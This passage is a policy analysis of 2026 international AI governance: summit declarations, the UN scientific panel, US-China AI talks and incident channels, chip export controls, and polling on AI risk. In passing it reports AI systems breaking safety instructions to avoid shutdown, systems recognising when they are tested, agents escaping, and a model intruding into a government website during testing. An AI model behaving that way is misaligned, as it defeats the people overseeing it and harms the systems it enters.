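The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and they named loss of control as one of those risks. Some of their other promises are definite enough for outsiders to check:

- Developers will be able to shut down the models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do, along with their limitations and known risks.
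- Governments will offer secure channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation.
- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository.

The first of these covers the period before release, which the Council of Europe's convention largely leaves out. But the wording is much weaker where a promise would be harder to keep. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits few evaluators now could argue that it need not admit more. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with the safety standards of national authorities, which means little in a country without such standards.

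On incidents, they agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Bengio had asked for a shared reporting mechanism less than seven weeks earlier. The French and Dutch versions each mention "verification" once, in a list of matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version leaves it out of the same list. None of the three versions specifies who would carry out verification or what they would check.

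CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, adds that it contains no shared limits on risk. The text supports the criticism, since it has no deadline, no penalty and no body to check whether signatories comply. The US, China, Google and Meta, which are among the most important actors, did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

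The British signature is more encouraging. The UK government rejected the 2025 Paris statement as too vague but accepted this one, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that the UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

### Bridgetown and the priorities of poorer states

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Global Issues, the organisers did not plan to negotiate an outcome and kept military uses off the agenda. The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity and a request from Guterres for a risk management framework.

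Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, had said of the framework in advance, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own arrangements for AI safety. Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on it and, as Xinhua reports, to develop it within a year. Member states can begin discussions much more easily than they can complete a framework, and Guterres will not be in office to press them to complete it.

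The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

Many of these governments see capacity as a condition of safety, although their emphasis on it is partly about development and can look like a diversion from catastrophic risk. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

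Good evidence supports her view. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A warning about a dangerous cyberattack is of little use to a government that has nobody to act on it. AI models can also be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles than in the languages their developers test, so the results of an American or British evaluation may not hold in Barbados.

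Mottley also wanted frontier laboratories to pay if one of their agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. Macron told the same summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris text before entering a market. Both proposals would give importing countries some influence without needing the agreement of the United States or China, although a market as small as Barbados would have little bargaining power alone.

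However, more computing power in poorer countries would not make frontier models safer. A regional pool of chips helps local researchers build and test systems, but it gives them no right to examine companies' unreleased models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Companies that sell AI stand to gain from this part of the agenda, which may be one reason it meets so little resistance.

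### The texts compared

| Text | Binding | Limit on development | Verification | Deadline | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | None | None | None, apart from dates for more summits | Most countries |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | No | Each company sets its own | None | Safety policies due by the Paris summit | Most Chinese developers |
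| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | No | Shared thresholds, to be worked out | None | Proposals due by the Paris summit | China |
| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | None, but parties must consider banning some uses | Parties report on themselves | First report within two years of joining | China |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | None | None | None | United States, United Kingdom |
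| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | None | None | None | No leading AI power |
| Geneva co-chairs' summary, July 2026 | No | None | None | None, apart from the next session in May 2027 | About 30 UN members |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | No | None, but developers must be able to shut models down | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | None | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| Bridgetown Call to Action and Guterres's request, November 2026 | No | None | Independent oversight, undefined | Framework within a year | States did not negotiate a text |

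Catastrophic risk received less emphasis after Seoul, then more again in the autumn of 2026. It was the reason for the Bletchley meeting, and at Seoul ministers tried to define how much risk was too much. It was a minor part of the Paris statement of 2025 and the Delhi declaration, and the main themes from Geneva were mostly access and rights. Loss of control was prominent again in the Paris Declaration, which came after the agents' escapes and the company heads' warnings earlier in 2026.

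Support has mostly moved the other way. About 90 countries and organisations endorsed a text on access and adoption, but only nine states had signed the Paris Declaration by the time the Dutch government published its list. The September leaders' call for control of frontier AI had more support, with 32 states and the European Commission behind it by 20 November. Bletchley is the exception, because both the United States and China signed a text about catastrophic harm. However, the text required nothing of them, so their signatures are weak evidence that they considered the issue a priority.

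### The bodies that now exist

The declarations have left behind several institutions, and these are probably the most durable result so far.

#### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Six months later, the Assembly appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two from any country. The panel must produce a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add shorter briefs. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel covers only non-military AI and will not set rules or prescribe policy.

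Nobody at the United Nations reviews or approves the panel's findings. The panel can therefore publish faster than the IPCC, whose key documents need governments' approval. But governments can also ignore the panel's conclusions more easily, because they never agreed to them.

The panel's resources are modest. Its first report acknowledges donors, and its secretariat includes staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. A scientific body that relies on donors is vulnerable if a few governments or foundations lose interest.

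The United Nations panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the tests less trustworthy.

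The 40 members include two Americans, two Chinese scientists and a Russian. No member has to endorse every sentence, but governments that disagree about AI policy now share an account of the danger written partly by their own scientists. The first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

#### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit led to a second scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also leads. It covers only general-purpose AI and its risks, whereas the UN panel also covers subjects such as agriculture, schools and culture. This makes the older report more useful to an official who wants to know about loss of control. The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak to every country because the General Assembly appointed it. The two are unlikely to contradict each other much, since Bengio has a leading role in both, but they compete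 for experts' time.

#### The network of safety institutes

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to connect their safety institutes. Early members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes included Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to GZERO Media's *National safety institutes assemble*. China was not a founding member. The American government hosted the network's meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

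The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names fit governments' preference at the time for talking about growth and national security. They do not prove that the institutes do less work on dangerous abilities, and a neutral name may help an institute survive a change of government. The signatories of the Paris Declaration want to use the network to make evaluation methods and results easier to compare between countries.

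### Do soft commitments lead to harder ones?

Supporters of voluntary texts argue that they are quick and that companies can sign them alongside states. The UN panel published its first findings ten months after the resolution that created it, while the Council of Europe's convention had no ratifications a year after it opened. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora say the United Nations could immediately take "no regret" actions, meaning steps that have no downside.

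Voluntary promises can also become law. After Seoul, most large developers published safety policies, and the *International AI Safety Report* counted 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. California then required the largest developers to publish theirs. Lawmakers found this easier because the companies were already doing it and would have struggled to argue that it was impossible.

Governments have a poorer record of keeping their own promises. Ministers said in 2024 that they would work out shared thresholds for severe risk, and more than two years later there are none. The Paris signatories of 2026 committed to "establishing" a common framework for evaluation, although testing and common methods had been on the agenda since Bletchley. Non-binding commitments seem to have worked best when they specified a company, a document for it to publish and a deadline. Guterres's request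 includes a date but does not name a government that must produce a draft.

Governments will have several chances to write one before his year ends. The Global Dialogue meets in May 2027, and Britain holds the G20 presidency that year. The General Assembly will also review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the panel.

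## The positions of the United States and China

The United States and China signed neither the September leaders' call nor the Paris Declaration, and a limit on frontier AI would fail unless both joined. If the United States stayed out, most frontier developers and three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters would be exempt. If China stayed out, Scher and colleagues estimate that American companies could pause for perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up. Other countries could not force either to comply through the United Nations, because each can veto Security Council sanctions.

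The United States and China differ less in their conduct on AI than in their public statements, which sound like opposites. President Trump rejects global control of AI, while President Xi Jinping says he wants AI to stay under human control.

### What Washington says and does

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026), he justified this by saying that AI's critics were the same people who had predicted disaster from global warming, that whoever masters the technology first would win, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution".

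The climate comparison is weak because it rests on Trump's false claim that climate change is a hoax, and because some of the loudest warnings about AI now come from company heads who would profit from its growth. His point about winning is more serious. If the first country to master AI gains a lasting advantage, a government that slows down takes a risk unless it can verify what its rival is doing. But this argument assumes that the winner could control the AI it built, which people worried about loss of control doubt.

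Kovac reports that Trump also said "we have to be careful", and Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. The department can prosecute someone who uses AI to commit fraud or break into a network. It is an odd choice for overseeing frontier models, because prosecutors mostly act after a crime and do not test software before its release. In December 2025, Trump had also directed the department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department enforces competition law, though, so it could help with one of Amodei's proposals by telling companies which agreements to slow down together would be legal.

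President Biden took a different approach. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 continued part of the work by calling for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed safety institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers.

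According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the administration also pressed Anthropic to disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Few governments have done anything as drastic to a frontier developer. The intervention suggests that officials take catastrophic misuse seriously, at least when a foreign rival might be responsible, but it is much weaker evidence that they are concerned about loss of control. Such pressure also gives companies no published standard to meet and other countries no rule to copy.

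Congress has done less. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which left states such as California free to act. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers of the most advanced systems take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. Amodei was still proposing compulsory outside testing as new legislation in November 2026, so the bill evidently has not become law. Possible reasons include lobbying and disagreement about whether federal law should override state law.

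### What Beijing says and does

Xi has called for international AI governance since October 2023, when he launched the Global AI Governance Initiative. In his most recent statement, at a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

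China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The Chinese government described its purposes as joint innovation, wider access for developing countries, and coordination of rules and technical standards. In Ho and colleagues' terms, it would combine a standards body with one that spreads access. China did not propose that it inspect data centres or limit training, so the organisation could achieve its stated purposes without restraining any frontier developer.

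The proposal suits Chinese interests, which is the main reason to doubt that it is chiefly about safety. A country that hosts the organisation and supplies many of its members with models would have a large say in the standards. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Ng (2026) observes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that China also used its role as host of the Asia-Pacific summit to contrast itself with protectionist powers. Calling for cooperation on AI fits that image and commits China to little while Washington refuses. But a government can want both influence and safety, as Britain did when it hosted the Bletchley summit.

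China has more binding domestic law on AI than the American federal government. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring of AI risks. A government framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, but it is only guidance.

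Much of this law protects the state from unwelcome speech. The Interim Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and they exempt companies and laboratories that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. Like the Council of Europe's convention, they therefore largely do not cover what happens before a model is released. A better test of Xi's commitment to human control would be whether regulators stopped a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

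China's absence from the September call is hard to interpret. Finland and Norway published the text on 21 September, two days before Xi began a state visit to Washington, and Trump attacked global control of AI the day after publication. Joining might have spoiled the visit. But China also did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement in 2024 or the Paris Declaration in November. It has signed broad declarations but, except for Bletchley, not texts about severe risk.

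### The road to the Washington summit

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the failure of those talks to the make-up of the delegations, and recommends including both senior officials and technical experts. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was brief and neither side could verify the other's compliance, but it concerned the most dangerous possible use of AI.

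When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Malay Mail (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors. This may be the easiest place to start, because terrorists with such a model would threaten both countries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected the talks to be broader than in 2024 and suggested that they could include youth employment. With an agenda that broad, the two governments could meet regularly without ever discussing the risk of losing control of AI.

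The first session took place in New York shortly before the September summit. According to Chinese state television, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it as part of their eighth round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Having the trade negotiators handle AI helps because both men have direct access to their leaders and meet often, but it also lets either side withhold cooperation on AI safety to gain concessions on tariffs or chips.

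After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Both accounts include a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

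| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Topics | Risks and benefits. Bessent later added testing before release and human judgment | Risks and benefits |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Result on AI at Shenzhen | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | Xi's call for coordination and human control, with no new agreement on AI |

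The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not the hypothetical systems that the Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit. He dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake, and had asked his followers on social media to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the term, but the Chinese ministry did not use it.

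Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Neither government described the talks as a step towards limits on AI.

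The summit produced no major breakthrough, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This is a fair case for modest agreements, because officials who already know each other can act faster in a crisis, even if they have never agreed on a policy.

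### How the incident channel would have to work

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they were setting up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and warned that their interests would not always coincide.

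A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert.

These gaps are easier to see if one imagines a recent incident involving a Chinese government website instead of an Australian one. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records.

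1. OpenAI would have to notice the intrusion and tell the US government. The channel can be no faster than this step, so it depends on domestic reporting rules as much as on diplomacy.
2. American officials would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Before the summit they had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. An intrusion that exposed no personal data might not qualify, although China could see any break-in to a government system as a threat.
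3. Somebody in Beijing would have to receive the warning, understand it and know whom to call. A diplomat without technical help could not judge whether the model was still active.
4. China would have to decide whether to believe that the intrusion was an accident. A spy agency caught inside a foreign network would have every reason to say the same.

The last step may be the hardest. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, gives the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example, but argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gave the same warning in May, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Experts on both sides agree on the problem, and solving it would not require either country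 to slow its AI development. The two governments could start with a list of example incidents, a named office in each capital staffed day and night, and a rehearsal.

A shared definition of a frontier model would also help. The Washington Examiner reports that the consultant Paul Triolo expected negotiators at the September talks to try to agree on one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

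### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, but it produced little on AI, and accounts of the results differ.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China confirms this, the agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or just that an officer switched the system on.

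The Chinese accounts do not mention a military agreement, but Xinhua's Chinese-language report says that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". One news aggregator, BigGo Finance, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails. This claim is best treated as unconfirmed, because the Chinese accounts do not mention guardrails and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

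Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Officials may have met privately, or the two sides may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, but they have published no agenda, list of participants or result, and no evidence that the incident channel works. Trade talks moved faster. The Board of Trade, which the leaders established in the same round of diplomacy, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and Chinese officials said that its working group on agriculture would meet soon. The difference suggests that the two governments give trade a higher priority, although tariffs are also easier to negotiate because both sides have done it for decades.

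Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and they expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami. A date for the dialogue and a named office for the channel would be small additions to the plan.

### Chip export controls

A new American restriction took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese laboratories could rent Nvidia chips located in other countries.

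The rule closes a gap in controls that began in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Trump has also loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that neither side announced new export controls around the Beijing summit in May. In early November, however, He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions in a call with Bessent (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative*, 2026). In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

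Critics argue that the controls make cooperation harder. To Beijing, an American proposal to manage AI risk together can look like another way to hold China back. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and that they expected more restrictions to follow. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. That would make a future agreement harder to verify, since inspectors could no longer rely on a few foreign suppliers to know how many chips China has.

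Supporters see the controls as leverage, because China wants something that only the United States and its partners can supply. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. A longer American lead would also give American companies more time to slow down for safety. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would let China earn access to chips by accepting inspections.

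So far events do not fully support either side. Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety on the day the new rule took effect, which suggests that the controls have not made cooperation impossible. But Beijing has broken off security talks before, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms-control consultations over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI talks are also a weak test of how much damage the controls do, because they have not required China to give up anything significant. Asking China to allow inspectors into its data centres would be a much stronger test.

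The United States can use export controls as leverage only if it is willing to relax them. Washington has not publicly offered to relax any control in return for safety tests or inspections, and its one large concession, on the H200, brought in money. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This would protect a modest technical exchange from the trade dispute, but it would also remove the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return for a binding limit.

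### What public statements can reveal

Trump has given different reasons for refusing limits on AI. At the United Nations he mocked the people who warn about AI, which suggests that he does not believe in the danger. About two days later, at the White House, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is a reason to refuse even if the danger is real. It is unclear from these statements which belief, if either, drives the policy, but they do show that he expects no political harm from refusing in public and that a negotiator would first have to address his concern about American leadership.

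Xi's endorsement of human control of AI reveals little about what he would give up for it, because almost nobody opposes human control. He also knows that Washington is unlikely to accept global rules, so he seldom has to show whether China would accept them.

Official summaries need the same caution, because each government chooses what to include. The Chinese accounts do not mention military AI, possibly because Bessent overstated a friendly remark or because Beijing preferred not to publicise a promise about its armed forces. A joint text would establish what the leaders had agreed, but it would not show whether their armed forces would comply.

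Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence. For the United States, these would include passing a law that requires companies to report serious incidents, or offering China chips in exchange for inspections. For China, they would include blocking a profitable but dangerous release, or letting foreign experts examine an unreleased model. Either government could also use the incident channel to report one of its own embarrassing failures before the other discovered it.

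## Polls, budgets and political attention

Six weeks after President Trump told the United Nations that he rejected global control of AI, Americans voted in midterm elections. Polls from those weeks show that most Americans worried about AI. When they chose a candidate, though, prices mattered to far more of them than AI did.

### How worried people are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The headline figure of 73% combines both groups, but "somewhat concerned" can include people who think the risk is remote and still want it looked into.

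The interviews took place from 24 to 27 September 2026, the week world leaders discussed AI in New York, so the news may have raised the figure. But 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The summer's reports of escaped AI agents do not seem to have changed people's general view of AI much.

The pollsters also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Most of the public does not see loss of control as the main danger, although it was prominent in the autumn's diplomatic texts.

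A survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, has the strongest sample. It drew 2,140 adults from the centre's randomly recruited panel, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

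Supporters of both parties held that view in similar numbers, but in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

Many voters also think their government has the wrong priorities. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that neither the administration nor Congress takes AI risks seriously. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 76% of all respondents and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Only 13% of respondents thought Trump put safety first.

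Views differ more widely between countries. Stanford HAI finds that majorities in most of the 30-plus countries it covers think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, although nervousness is growing. Southeast Asians are the most optimistic and trust their own governments the most to regulate AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* uses a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries to argue that Europeans are neither enthralled nor terrified by AI.

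China is among the countries most optimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. However, online samples in China overrepresent educated city dwellers, and some people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The survey question also does not measure how many Chinese people worry about losing control of AI, since someone can like a translation app and still fear a much more capable system.

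AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%, and more than a third put it at 10% or higher. Most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and the survey predates three years of rapid progress in AI.

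### Support for an international agreement

Most people favour international rules on AI, but by smaller margins than they favour domestic ones. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which pools results from many surveys, finds average agreement of 61.6% with international AI governance across ten countries. Average agreement is 59.5% for an AI treaty, based on four questions asked in a single country, and 73% for general regulation of AI. These averages combine questions with different wording, so small differences between them mean little.

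The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, shows the same pattern. 55% of respondents supported coordinating standards with allies and 26% opposed it. Among both Democrats and Republicans, this was the least popular of the 15 measures the institute compares by party. The question was about allies, so it does not measure how many Americans would accept an agreement with China, which any limit on frontier AI would need.

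People can see China as a rival in AI and still support shared oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans rated their country's dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably, but preferred governance by multinational bodies and partnerships between governments and companies. The study suggests that voters would tolerate an international body, but it does not suggest that they would give up an American lead to get one.

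### How much the wording matters

Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternative that the pollster offers.

| Survey | What respondents could choose | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
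| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options on the pace of development | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The highest figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its numbers come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. In the same survey, 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development. The two shares add up to far more than 100%, so many people must have supported both a pause and slow development. They may have taken "pause" to mean little more than "be careful".

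When Quinnipiac made people choose, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop, so 77% wanted some kind of restraint. Restraint is therefore popular even without a biased question, but the popularity of a complete halt depends largely on one.

The AI Policy Institute ran a similar test, asking voters to choose between a local ban on data centres and each of two alternatives. Voters preferred the ban by 57% to 21% when the alternative was data centres without any AI rules. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38% and more voters chose the alternative. Campaigners who cite the 57% as proof that the public wants prohibition leave out this second result.

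Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, probably inflates some of the strongest results. The institute asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements, including one that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Agreement ranged from 82% to 86% and averaged 84%. In five other questions, voters had to choose between stricter oversight and a lighter approach, and an average of 68% chose stricter oversight.

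Some of that 16-point difference may come from the subject, since hardly anyone objects to an off switch in principle. A proper test would ask a random half of the sample whether they agree with the opposite statement, such as that companies may build AI smarter than humans before they can control it. If 20% agreed, true support for the original statement would be near 80%, close to the published 82%. If 40% agreed, the published figure would be badly inflated.

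Even so, oversight had majority support in all eight of the institute's framings. The weakest result was 59% to 23%, for national-security testing of the most capable models. The institute recruits volunteers from online panels, so its stated margin of error of 4.2 points is less dependable than for a random sample. But large majorities of AP-NORC's randomly recruited panel also favored human control, so the institute's results are unlikely to be due simply to unusually anxious volunteers.

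Wording also affects experts' answers. AI Impacts gave randomly chosen researchers different versions of its question about extinction. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about AI in general, but 10% when it specified that humans would be unable to control AI. A catastrophe from loss of control is only one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than AI catastrophe in general. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they do not show how large it is.

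### Where AI ranks among other issues

Salience falls quickly as the question leaves people less room to care about everything.

| What the pollster asked Americans | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? (September 2026) | 73% | |
| Is this among the most important issues for your vote? (October 2026) | 35% | Economy 85%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
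| What is the country's most important problem, in your own words? (to September 2026) | 1% or less | Government 26%, inflation 17% |

The middle row comes from an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Respondents could name as many issues as they liked. More than a third chose AI, a large share for a subject that played little part in earlier elections, but well over twice as many chose the economy.

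The last row is from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* and slightly understates concern about AI. Gallup has no separate category for AI, only one for the advancement of computers and technology, and it might count an answer like "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment instead. Even if Gallup missed several people worried about AI for each one it counted, AI would still rank far below inflation.

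PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that on election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the top issue and about three in ten the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including immigration and AI.

Data centres are the AI issue most likely to affect how people vote. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 61% of registered voters disliked elected officials who supported building them nearby, while 8% liked such officials. In a separate Gallup poll cited by EconoTimes, 30% of voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their choice for Congress. But a politician can satisfy these voters by having a data centre built in another county, without doing anything about dangerous models.

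#### Worried, but not voting on it

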